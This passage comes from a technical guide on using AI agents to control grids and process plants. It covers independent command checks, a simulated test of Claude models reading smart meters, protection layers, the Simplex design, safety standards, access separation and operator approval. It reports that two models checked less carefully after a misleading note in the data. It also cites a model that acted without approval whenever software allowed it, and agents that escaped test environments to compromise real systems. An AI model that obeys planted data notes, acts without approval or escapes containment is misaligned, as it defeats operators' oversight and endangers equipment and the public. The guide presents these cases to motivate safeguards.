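The solar units' own telemetry did almost as well as the smart meters, because a wrong phase label doesn't change a unit's voltage reading. Smart meters aren't fully independent of the solver, since the utility takes each meter's phase from the same records the solver uses. One wrong label can therefore cause errors in both the prediction and the interpretation of the meter's reading. Whether a source counts as independent depends on which error the owner is worried about.

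The full check still let through 12% of unsafe requests, mostly after quarter steps. It also refused 30% of safe requests when a phase label was wrong. Those refusals were useful because an operator should look at a feeder whose model is wrong.

The 22% refused with correct records is a loss of solar power, mainly for requests close to the limit. With the meter rule alone, the check refused 56% of safe requests that would have ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An owner could therefore use the extra checks only for requests predicted to end close to the limit. Reading more meters raised refusals from 11% with one meter to 37% with sixteen, because each additional meter is another chance for an error to make a safe request appear to exceed the limit. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, so this method is too slow for an emergency.

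The full check also reduced unsafe approvals caused by other data errors, from 24% to 10% when a line's recorded impedance was wrong and from 12% to 3% when an inverter's voltage-control setting was wrong. Larger errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, made the measurements inconsistent enough for a standard statistical test to catch. In those cases, the ordinary check approved no unsafe requests, but it also refused every safe one until someone corrected the record.

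Deliberately falsified telemetry also defeats checks that rely on it. In those tests, a check that fed four independent meter readings into the state estimator let through 32% of unsafe requests, while one that recomputed the claim directly from the same readings let through 8% at the same refusal rate. The estimator averaged the new readings with the false data, which moved its estimate only about a sixth of the way back to the truth. However, it did better than the direct check when inverter settings were wrong.

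### Claude models with access to the meters

An agent could also do this checking itself. Xia gave three Anthropic language models the state estimate, the solver, up to 12 meter readings and one trial step, then asked them to approve, partly approve, reject or escalate each request. The models did not have to use the meters. One part of the study had 50 cases with a wrong phase label, of which 23 were unsafe to approve in full.

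| Who decided | Episodes with meter readings | Episodes with a trial step | Violations in 23 unsafe phase-label cases | Requested output released, safe cases with correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | none | none | 13 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 25% | 4 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 89% | 1 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 92% | 0 | 68% |

All three models did much better than the script by looking for evidence that the script ignored. They accepted false telemetry less readily than the ordinary check did, although Xia had expected no difference. But the sample is too small to rank the models reliably. An agent that causes a violation in 12% of such cases would have about a one in twenty chance of causing none in 23.

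In safe cases with correct records, their caution meant they released between 68% and 76% of the requested solar output, mostly because they approved only part of it. The script combined with Xia's independent check released 96%. That difference would cost money for a utility that pays for curtailed solar power.

When Xia put the checking procedure in the prompt, violations didn't clearly fall. They went from 4 to 1 for Haiku, from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus, and chance could explain all three changes. A script that followed the written procedure exactly caused 6 violations. Rules simple enough to write in a prompt were cruder than the statistical tests in the check's software.

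Two of the models also checked less carefully after a note in the data said that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the solver predicted the largest rise. Opus was unaffected. When Xia applied the independent check to the decisions the agents had made without one, it blocked every violation linked to the note and left one violation among the 69 phase-label decisions. The check reduced the safe output released by at most four percentage points. These results give owners a good reason to let the check, not the agent, choose which meters to read.

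### Voluntary and compulsory checking

In a further trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. If the check accepted a setting, it issued a token, a code valid only for that setting. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent submitted, while in the compulsory version it carried out only approvals with a matching token. For comparison, Xia also ran two scripts through the same test. Both screened requests with the estimate and the solver, but one then submitted only settings the check had accepted, and the other never called the check.

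| Who decided | Violations when voluntary, of 164 unsafe cases | Violations when compulsory | Safe output released, voluntary | Safe output released, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 | 77% | 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 | 81% | 79% |
| Script that always verifies | 11 | 11 | 77% | 77% |
| Script that never verifies | 72 | 0 | 97% | 0% |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce the two models' violations, and the small increases are consistent with chance. When the check was optional, Haiku had already used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. The few approvals they submitted without a matching token happened to cause no violations. Nearly all the remaining violations were settings that the check had wrongly verified, and requiring agents to use the check doesn't correct those errors.

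The script that never verified its requests shows why the check should be mandatory. It caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was mandatory. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the grid then carried out none of the script's requests, safe or unsafe. Still, a check should block all requests from an agent that ignores it.

The two scripts make it possible to estimate what skipping costs. With voluntary checking, the one that always verified caused violations in 6.7% of unsafe cases, and the one that never did caused them in 43.9%. If an agent verifies a share c of such cases, chosen at random, its violation rate is

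c × 6.7% + (1 − c) × 43.9%

At c = 0.9, the rate is about 10.4%. A compulsory check removes the second term, whatever its size. That term was close to zero for these two models in November 2026, but an owner can't assume c will stay near 1 after a model update, a new prompt or a misleading note. One of the models tested on the Greek transmission assistant described earlier acted without approval in every run where software didn't prevent it.

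To reduce the violations that remain, the owner has to improve the check, and the clearest opportunity is to use a larger trial step. For the two models, 44 of the 135 settings that the check verified after a quarter step were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half step. The owner could send a request to an operator whenever there is no room for a half step. This would probably lead to more refusals of safe requests, and Xia did not test that exact rule.

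All of these results come from one author's simulations of one feeder in steady conditions. Xia deliberately placed every request near the voltage limit, designed the agents' tools, and tested only one company's models. The comparison between checks is more convincing than the absolute rates, because Xia tested every check on the same requests with the same simulated meters.

### Shared data in a plant

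Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial in a factory or tank farm, but the same problem can arise there. On 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck, according to *Buncefield*, an official account of the accident by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group. An agent reading that gauge would have concluded that the level was steady. Checking that conclusion against the operator's screen, the alarm list or the recorded trend would not have revealed the error if all three took their data from the same gauge.

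An owner's engineers can look for such dependence in advance by listing the sensor, communication route and records behind each number the check uses, then crossing out everything the agent also relies on. If nothing is left, the check can catch the agent's reasoning errors but not a fault in the data.

A flow meter on the tank's inlet could supply the missing evidence. If 300 cubic metres an hour enter a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres and nothing leaves, the level should rise by 0.6 metres an hour. A gauge that shows no change after half an hour is almost certainly wrong. The engineer compares an expected change with a measured one, as in the trial step, but here the change comes from the filling.

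Buncefield had an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically, but it was inoperable that night, so nothing warned the control room. An owner who relies on a separate meter or switch has to test it regularly, because its failure may go unnoticed until the gauge fails too.

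## Protection that works without the agent

Wrong data can cause the agent, its command check and the operator to fail together, so an owner needs protection that still works when all three have failed. Most grids and plants already have devices that provide this protection by responding to the condition of the equipment, no matter who sent the command. An agent's mistakes make these devices operate more often, and an agent with the wrong access rights can disable them.

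### Devices that respond to the equipment

Three simpler protections supplement relays and safety instrumented systems. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition holds, such as starting a heater before water covers it. A relief valve needs no software or electricity because a spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel forces it open. A rate limit in the PLC restricts how fast a setting may change. If the limit is 2°C every ten minutes, an agent that wrongly raises a reactor's target from 60°C to 90°C needs about two and a half hours, which gives operators time to notice.

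| Protection | What it prevents | What it does not prevent | How an agent could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Damage from excess current | Loss of supply to customers | Changing the trip setting |
| Interlock | An action in a forbidden condition | Harm from permitted actions | Setting a bypass |
| Relief valve | A vessel bursting as pressure builds | Loss of the contents | Closing a motorised valve in front of it |
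| Safety instrumented system | A process passing a set limit | Hazards its designers did not consider | Disabling a sensor or raising the limit |
| Rate limit | A sudden change | A slow change to a bad value | Sending the command by another route |

Protective actions that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. The standard requires designers to identify such combinations, such as several vessels releasing gas at once to the same flare (a stack that burns it off). An agent that shut down five units within a minute could cause such a release, which is another reason to limit its total effect as well as each command.

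### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is one complete protective action, from the sensor to the valve or breaker. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when it is needed. IEC 61511 and the more general standard it is based on, IEC 61508, use this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
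|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The probability depends on maintenance as well as design. A stuck valve may show no sign of trouble until someone tests it or the process needs it. If such failures occur λ times a year and staff test the valve every T years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

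PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

With λ at 0.02, a yearly test gives a PFD of 0.01, and a test every five years gives 0.05.

Ordinary control equipment gets much less credit. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an owner may not claim that a control system built to ordinary standards reduces risk by a factor of 10 or more, or assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, about once in 11 years. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses similar values for quick assessments, with a PFD of 0.1 for the ordinary control system and 0.01 for a relief valve with adequate design and inspection. A response agent and a command check that run on the same control computers count as ordinary equipment.

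Good test results alone don't give an agent a safety integrity level (SIL). An agent that makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 test cases has not reached SIL 2, because the levels also require a controlled process for designing, checking and changing the system. According to the standard, engineers can assess many of the causes of failure in a design only qualitatively. These clauses date from 2003, and IEC (2026) reissued the 61511 series in June, so an owner should work from the current text.

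### How much the layers reduce the risk

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an agent makes two dangerous proposals a year, the command check misses 1 in 10, the operator misses 1 in 5 of those that remain, and the safety system fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the number of accidents a year is

2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500 years. The safety system has to act 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years.

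Now suppose that one fifth of the dangerous proposals, 0.4 a year, come from wrong data that also blinds the check and the operator. All of these reach the safety system. The other 1.6 meet the same layers as before:

0.4 × 0.01 + 1.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.004 + 0.00032 = 0.00432

Accidents now happen about eleven times as often, or roughly once every 230 years. Safety trips rise from 0.04 to 0.432 a year, or about one every 28 months. The common cause accounts for a fifth of the dangerous proposals but 93% of the accidents.

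An owner who assumed that failures are independent might spend money in the wrong place. The table starts from the second case and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Safety trips a year | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.432 | 0.00432 |
| Check misses 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10 | 0.403 | 0.00403 |
| Wrong data causes one tenth of the proposals instead of one fifth | 0.236 | 0.00236 |
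| Safety system fails 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 | 0.432 | 0.00043 |

Making the check ten times better prevents only 7% of the accidents, because it still cannot detect wrong data. Halving the share of proposals that come from wrong data prevents 45%. A better safety system prevents 90%, but it trips just as often, and each trip stops production or cuts off supply.

Protection that prevents an accident may therefore still cause an outage. In this example there are about a hundred trips for every accident, so the trips cost the owner more in total unless an accident costs more than a hundred times as much as a trip. Comparing costs isn't enough if the accident could kill someone, but the cost of trips still gives an owner with an excellent safety system a reason to reduce the agent's errors. On a grid, a trip can also push power onto other lines and overload them, as happened in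 the 2011 blackout.

The calculation assumes that the wrong data never reaches the safety system. If one in twenty of the wrong-data proposals came from a sensor that the safety system also used, that system would not act on them, and accidents would rise to about 0.024 a year, more than five times the previous figure. IEC 61511 requires designers to look for this kind of link between the equipment that creates a dangerous situation and the equipment that has to respond to it, and to record the assumed sources of such situations and how often they arise. An agent is a new source, so designers should revisit that record when one is installed, even if the safety system hasn't changed.

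### Simplex: a simple controller takes over

A safety instrumented system typically stops the process, whereas the Simplex design aims to keep it running under a simpler controller. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that chooses which of them controls the equipment. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses such an arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

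The simple controller can do less than the complex one. It only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, in which the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

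Simplex works only if the switch comes early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the condition in terms of two sets of states. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system within the recoverable set from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable, because the equipment is already moving towards a limit too fast to stop. The decision module must act before the system leaves the recoverable set, so it switches at a margin inside the edge:

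margin = fastest possible rate of change × time between checks

In a hypothetical reactor that must stay below 90°C, the temperature can rise by at most 3°C a minute. The simple controller opens the cooling valve fully, which takes two minutes to stop the rise, so the reactor is recoverable up to 84°C. If the temperature is checked once a minute, it can rise another 3°C between checks, so control has to switch from the agent to the simple controller at 81°C.

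A designer who used the ordinary rise of 1.4°C a minute from the earlier reactor example would set the switch at 85.8°C. If the temperature rose faster than that, it could be just under 85.8°C at one check, 88.8°C at the next, and almost 95°C before the cooling took effect. The reactor would pass its limit even though the decision module had worked as designed.

A command check examines only the commands a response agent sends, so it cannot help if the agent does nothing while the temperature climbs. Simplex can, because its decision module monitors the temperature itself. The module takes over whether the problem comes from a bad command, a slow answer or no answer.

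*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the simple controller and the decision module must themselves run correctly. If all three share a computer, one crash can stop them all. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip. But separate hardware doesn't help if the decision module reads a faulty temperature sensor.

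Engineers also need a simple backup controller that they can verify, and one is not always available. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In simulations, their method prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. Engineers can therefore choose from more backup controllers, but safety then depends on the checks, which have to run fast enough.

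On a grid, there may be no backup that avoids all harm. If the three-line network loses its first line while the town draws 200 MW, a simple controller could bring the other two lines back within their ratings by disconnecting 40 MW of customers, causing a local outage. Spare generation in the town would allow a less harmful backup if it could start before the lines overheated.

### What standards allow for AI in safety functions

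ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, gives guidance on AI in and around safety functions. The text reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It sorts uses of AI by their position relative to the safety function, with illustrative examples in a table.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
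|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to shut a reactor down |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the safety system's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model helps to write or test its program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent's commands make shutdowns more frequent |
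| D | Outside, with enough separation to have no effect on it | An agent summarises maintenance records |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The report doesn't classify language models by name, but a large one seems more likely to belong in Class III, since engineers cannot use its weights to work out how it will respond to a new alarm.

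The report offers no accepted route for Class III at levels A1 to C, but at level D, existing methods for reducing risk apply to every class. The boundary between C and D therefore matters to the owner of a response agent. The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act, and an agent that operates equipment fits that description. The owner cannot call it level D merely because the safety system runs on another computer.

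The boundary between the AI and the independent protection is difficult to draw in a system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) uses small machine-learning models, not a language model, to forecast how leaking gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen burns. A conventional emergency shutdown, independent of the AI, triggers automatically at that level. Flehmig and colleagues call a shutdown costly and disruptive, and they want the forecasts to help operators avoid it.

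They place the AI at level D because it is not part of the shutdown function. But its purpose is to make shutdowns less frequent, which is close to the report's example of level C. Their design lets the AI and the shutdown system use the same sensor readings. If a hydrogen sensor reads too low, that error could both produce a reassuring forecast and keep the shutdown from triggering. The main safeguard is sound because the AI cannot block the shutdown, but a reassuring forecast and the absence of a shutdown are not independent evidence that the room is safe. The models were tested on recorded releases in an open-ended channel, not on a ship.

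A technical report only gives guidance, and binding requirements are still being developed. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for AI in safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

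IEC 61508 is also being revised. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body BSI's draft of the third edition, covers Class I software, and Class II in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November, according to IEC (2026), and the published wording could differ from the draft. An owner who wanted to put a language model inside a safety function would currently have no recognised method for showing that it was safe enough.

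### Access rights and separate networks

An agent that works in an engineer's session inherits the engineer's access rights. Control software usually checks which account has logged in and cannot distinguish a person from a program. Suppose an engineer asks an agent on a plant workstation to find out why one pump controller keeps losing its connection. The engineer's account can also load programs into forty other controllers, change alarm limits and open the configuration of the safety system. The agent can do all of this through the engineer's login, saved passwords and open connections.

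If the agent reloads an old copy of the pump program, the controller receives a valid instruction from an authorised account, and the log shows the engineer's name. The owner may have told the agent to give only advice, but that limit exists only in its instructions. To enforce it, the owner needs to give the agent the limited account described earlier, with credentials that expire, and run the agent on a computer that holds no one else's passwords. Changes to the safety system should require a separate account and workstation. Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch, which software cannot turn, that blocks program changes while it is in the "run" position.

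For an agent that only reads or advises, the strongest separation is one-way data transfer. A typical device has a light transmitter on the plant side and a receiver on the agent's side, with no transmitter in the other direction, so measurements can leave the plant but commands have no physical path back. The device does not protect against bad advice or against commands sent through a second, forgotten connection.

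An agent that acts after approval needs a path for sending commands. The owner can keep the one-way link for measurements and build a separate route that carries only the listed commands, through the command check, to the listed equipment. The safety system should accept nothing from that route. Under the IEC 61511 test of independence, neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to them may be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. An owner could easily overlook the agent's programming access, since an agent on a shared engineering workstation may have it even when no equipment is faulty.

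A network diagram shows what engineers intended to build, so it cannot prove that systems are actually separate. At the Hatch nuclear plant, as described earlier, an office computer could change data on the control system. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and compromised real companies' systems. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, urges infrastructure operators to treat these incidents as near-misses.

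Staff should test the separation with the agent's own account, from the agent's own computer. They should use spare controllers or a planned stop, because any attempt that succeeds will change the equipment. A basic set of tests is:

1. Try to reach every controller, safety system and relay that the agent should not be able to reach.
2. Send a forbidden command, and a permitted command that skips the command check.
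3. Search the agent's computer for passwords, keys and open sessions that belong to other people.
4. Disconnect the agent's computer and confirm that the control loops, alarms and operator screens still work.
5. Trigger the safety function while the agent is sending commands to the same equipment, and confirm that the safety function prevails.

A new tool, a replaced firewall or a supplier's temporary remote connection can open a path that did not exist during the last test, so staff should repeat the relevant tests after each such change.

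### Returning to conventional or manual control

When the agent fails or someone switches it off, the PLCs and operators have to keep the system running without it. A watchdog timer can trigger this handover. The agent's software sends a signal every few seconds, and if the signal stops, the PLC takes back control. The timer detects a crash but not a bad decision, because an agent working on the wrong problem still sends the signal.

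Engineers also have to decide which settings the PLC uses when it runs without the agent. If it keeps the agent's last target and that target was wrong, the plant continues towards the same accident. For many loops, it is better for the PLC to return at a limited rate to a value that engineers have approved in advance.

Returning to the earlier settings can be dangerous if the agent stops halfway through a sequence. In the repair sequence for the three-line network, the agent first raises generation in the town and then opens the first line, which leaves the other two exactly at their ratings. If the fallback then restores the old generator settings, it overloads both lines. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe fallback for every stage of a sequence. At this stage, the safe fallback would be to hold the generators at their current settings and call an operator.

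The operator must also be able to stop the process without the agent or any of its software. Unless the designers specify otherwise, IEC 61511 requires a manual way to do this, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the safety system's logic. The standard also requires the process to stay in the safe state until a reset. The agent should not be allowed to perform that reset, since it may be acting on the same misunderstanding that caused the trip.

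Manual control takes people and time. Suppose a containment agent wrongly isolates the pump controllers at twelve water towers, each with four hours of supply. If a technician needs an hour to reach a site and restart its pump, two technicians can restart eight pumps before the other four towers run dry. The owner needs either a third technician on call or a limit that stops the agent after it has isolated eight towers' controllers.

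## Human approval of the agent's commands

Human approval of an agent's commands protects equipment only if the operator would refuse a bad one. The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, usually from a proposal that looks like all the others, whereas a technician who drives out to restart an isolated pump already knows. To recognize and refuse a bad command, the operator needs time, information from a source other than the agent, knowledge of the process, and the authority and willingness to say no.

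Suppose the state estimate puts the town's load at 150 MW instead of the true 165 MW, as in the earlier example, and the agent proposes to open the first of the three parallel lines. An operator who has ten seconds to decide can do little more than read the proposal. Extending that to ten minutes won't help without other data, because the operator will repeat the agent's arithmetic and reach the same wrong answer. A separate meter at the town's substation that reads 165 MW would give the operator a reason to refuse, but only if the operator knows the line ratings and recognizes that the two load figures should agree.

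Some operators have the authority to refuse the agent's commands but rarely use it. Approving is easier if a refusal requires a written explanation while an approval takes one click, or if managers count refusals as delays. An owner who wants operators to refuse commands when they should has to make refusing at least as easy as approving.

### How much time a person has

The time available for approval ranges from none to several hours.

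| Event | Time available | Can a person approve the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Arc on a 500-kilovolt line, Arizona, 2011 | 43 milliseconds | No |
| Two overloaded transformers in the same blackout | Under 40 seconds | No |
| Reactor 14°C below its limit, warming by 3°C a minute | Under 5 minutes | Only if the command is simple and ready |
| Simulated reactor with a cooling fault | 18 minutes until a field worker repairs it | Yes, for most adjustments |
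| Overload on the lines to San Diego, 2011 | CAISO assumed 30 minutes, but the lines opened about 11 minutes after the first fault | Only if the operator knows the real limit |
| Water tower whose pump has stopped | About 4 hours | Yes |

For each line, the owner has to look up how long the rating permits an overload and whether an automatic scheme will act sooner. NERC requires an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, but this does not mean that every overload may last that long.

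The operator gets only part of the time in the table:

operator's time = time until the limit − agent's response time − time for the command to take effect

The reactor in the third row is at 76°C and has a limit of 90°C. Suppose the agent needs one minute to produce a proposal and the cooling valve needs two minutes to stop the rise. If the temperature climbs by 1.4°C a minute, it reaches the limit in ten minutes, which leaves the operator seven minutes to decide. At 3°C a minute, the operator has about 100 seconds. If the operator does not answer in that time, conventional protection has to act, because a busy operator's silence does not count as approval.

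### Forty proposals a shift

If an agent makes 40 proposals in an eight-hour shift and 1% of them are wrong, the operator receives one wrong proposal every two and a half shifts on average. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking all 40 proposals takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of the shift, on top of the operator's other work.

An operator who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time, so operators learn from daily experience to check less. Over 220 shifts a year, the operator sees 8,800 proposals, about 88 of them wrong. If the records show only ten refusals that year, the operator has stopped at most ten of the 88.

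A good command check makes the remaining bad proposals harder for the operator to catch. If the check removes nine out of ten bad proposals, the operator sees one bad proposal every 25 shifts, among 990 good ones. Those that remain are also the ones the check could not distinguish from safe proposals. The owner should still install the check, since it prevents far more harm than it adds, but should not expect an operator to stay alert for an event that happens about once a month.

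### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It takes two forms. An operator may overlook an overloaded line because the agent didn't mention it, or disconnect the wrong line because the agent recommended it. The report notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

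In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was wrong in a quarter of the trials. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. The interface design affected how often they followed the advice, but didn't detectably change how well they told good advice from bad. With one design they overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice, and with another, 35% and 23%.

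If an operator behaved like the average participant, about one bad proposal would get through every four shifts, compared with one every two and a half shifts without the operator's review. The operator would also refuse 11 good proposals each shift, and only about one refusal in 70 would be justified. An owner would soon press the operator to refuse less. The participants were not plant operators, and 25% of the advice they saw was wrong. People who see wrong advice in only 1% of cases would probably refuse fewer proposals, both good and bad. The earlier calculation of layered protection assumed that an operator misses one bad proposal in five, but these participants missed three in five.

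Some evidence suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies, nine of which found the bias. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where other studies of experts doing realistic work found the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the remaining participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly.

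*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that a sample from the United States Military Academy was less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training can reduce this bias. But people who enter a military academy differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from training.

Even trained people may perform well only when the AI's advice is good. In a patient-monitoring test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. The research team argues that such tests should also measure how people respond to mediocre and poor predictions. Two of the most relevant control-room studies did not measure this.

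### Tests in control rooms

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25, and the analysis included 87 of them. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had software that filtered out less important alarms. The third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover.

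Each participant faced two faults in a methanol tank's pressure system and one in the reactor's cooling. In both tank faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. The cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The AI did not significantly improve performance on this fault, although its users acknowledged more alarms.

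Filtering the alarms did help during the flood, when the second group made fewer errors than the first and kept the reactor under control for longer. With about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. The benefit from filtering is also uncertain, because the study made about thirty comparisons between each pair of groups, and one or two would look significant by chance. Still, an owner whose operators face hundreds of alarms an hour should probably fix the alarm system before adding AI proposals to it.

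*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* describes an experiment in which students worked through an emergency procedure in a simulated nuclear plant. In one version, the automation acted only after they approved. In the other, it acted unless they intervened, and prompted them only for critical decisions. Total workload did not differ significantly between the versions for the 35 participants whose ratings were compared. Participants rated time pressure lower when the automation waited for approval (19 out of 100, against 28), but they took about 24% longer to react to a simultaneous second task. Approval may therefore draw some attention away from the rest of the control room, though results from novices working alone are weak evidence about an experienced crew.

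The best evidence from working operators concerns GridOptions, a tool used at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. It forecasts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and suggests switching plans to relieve them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision tools in a control room and says the field is still at an early stage.

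GridOptions, a decision-support tool, shows the operator several plans with the evidence for and against each, rather than a single plan to approve. The operator chooses one and carries it out. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who used it. All eight completed the tasks, four without help. Their trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

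Three operators also rated their workload, and all gave it the lowest possible score. Viebahn and colleagues had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first test, and two of the paper's five authors are affiliated with TenneT, which uses the tool. More importantly, no test included a poor suggestion. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening the substation drawing, because they already knew which switches a plan would use. That saves time when the plan is the usual one, but an operator with this habit could fail to notice that a plan differed from the usual one by one switch.

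### Keeping manual skill

Operators need practice to judge an agent's proposed commands, and they lose that practice when the agent does most of the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators in older nuclear plants learned by working the controls and noticing vibration and sound, but operators in advanced reactors may perform few manual actions during routine operation.

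The same could happen in a grid control room. Suppose 12 operators share 600 feeder faults a year, so each plans the switching for 50. If an agent handles 95% of them, each operator is left with two or three a year. Those will mostly be the faults that the agent could not handle, so operators will have had little practice when they face the hardest ones.

The owner can schedule practice for operators without the agent. For example, each operator might plan the response to a few real faults a month before seeing the agent's proposal, and handle an alarm flood on a simulator twice a year with the agent switched off. This takes time, but it lets the owner compare the agent's plans with those of people who have not seen them.

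### An approval step that invites refusal

The approval screen should show what the command would do and where each number came from. For the proposal to open the first line, it might show the following.

| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Open line 1 |
| Predicted result | Lines 2 and 3 carry 75 MW each; rating 80 MW |
| Result if one more line fails | The last line carries 150 MW, 188% of its rating |
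| Source of the load figure | State estimate, 14:02, 150 MW |
| Independent reading | Substation meter, 14:01, 165 MW |
| Source of the ratings | Equipment record, last checked in March 2024 |
| If nobody acts | No limit exceeded in the next hour |

The two load figures are the most useful lines, because a mismatch between them shows the operator what to investigate. The last line shows whether it is safe to wait. More detail may not help, since richer interfaces did not make people better at spotting wrong advice in the experiment described above. Software should therefore highlight the mismatch instead of leaving the operator to find it.

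For commands that could cut off a large area or injure someone, the software can require a reason before it accepts an approval. The reason should cite evidence that the agent did not supply, such as a reading from another meter or a call from the crew on site, so "agent recommends" would not count. If the software asks for this on all 40 proposals, operators will start pasting in the same sentence, so the owner should require it only for the few commands with the worst consequences.

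An hourly limit on proposals gives the operator time to check each one. Forty proposals spread evenly over eight hours leave 12 minutes for each, but a storm may bring 20 in one hour, leaving only three minutes for each. If a check takes five minutes and the operator can spend half of each hour on checks, the limit should be six an hour. The agent must then submit the most urgent proposals first, and the owner needs a second operator or a fixed playbook to handle the rest. The operator should also be able to see how many proposals are waiting, because one may concern a line that is already overloaded.

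An approval can go out of date. If the town's load is 152 MW and rising by 2 MW a minute, the first line can be opened without exceeding the ratings for only four more minutes. The command check should run again on new measurements just before the command goes out, and cancel the approval if the result has changed.

The owner can test whether approval works by mixing known bad proposals in with the agent's real ones and using software to block the planted ones from reaching the equipment. If the agent itself makes one bad proposal every two and a half shifts, it would take 50 shifts to see how an operator handles 20 of them. Planted proposals provide that evidence within a few weeks and also give operators a reason to keep checking.

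### Software that enforces approval

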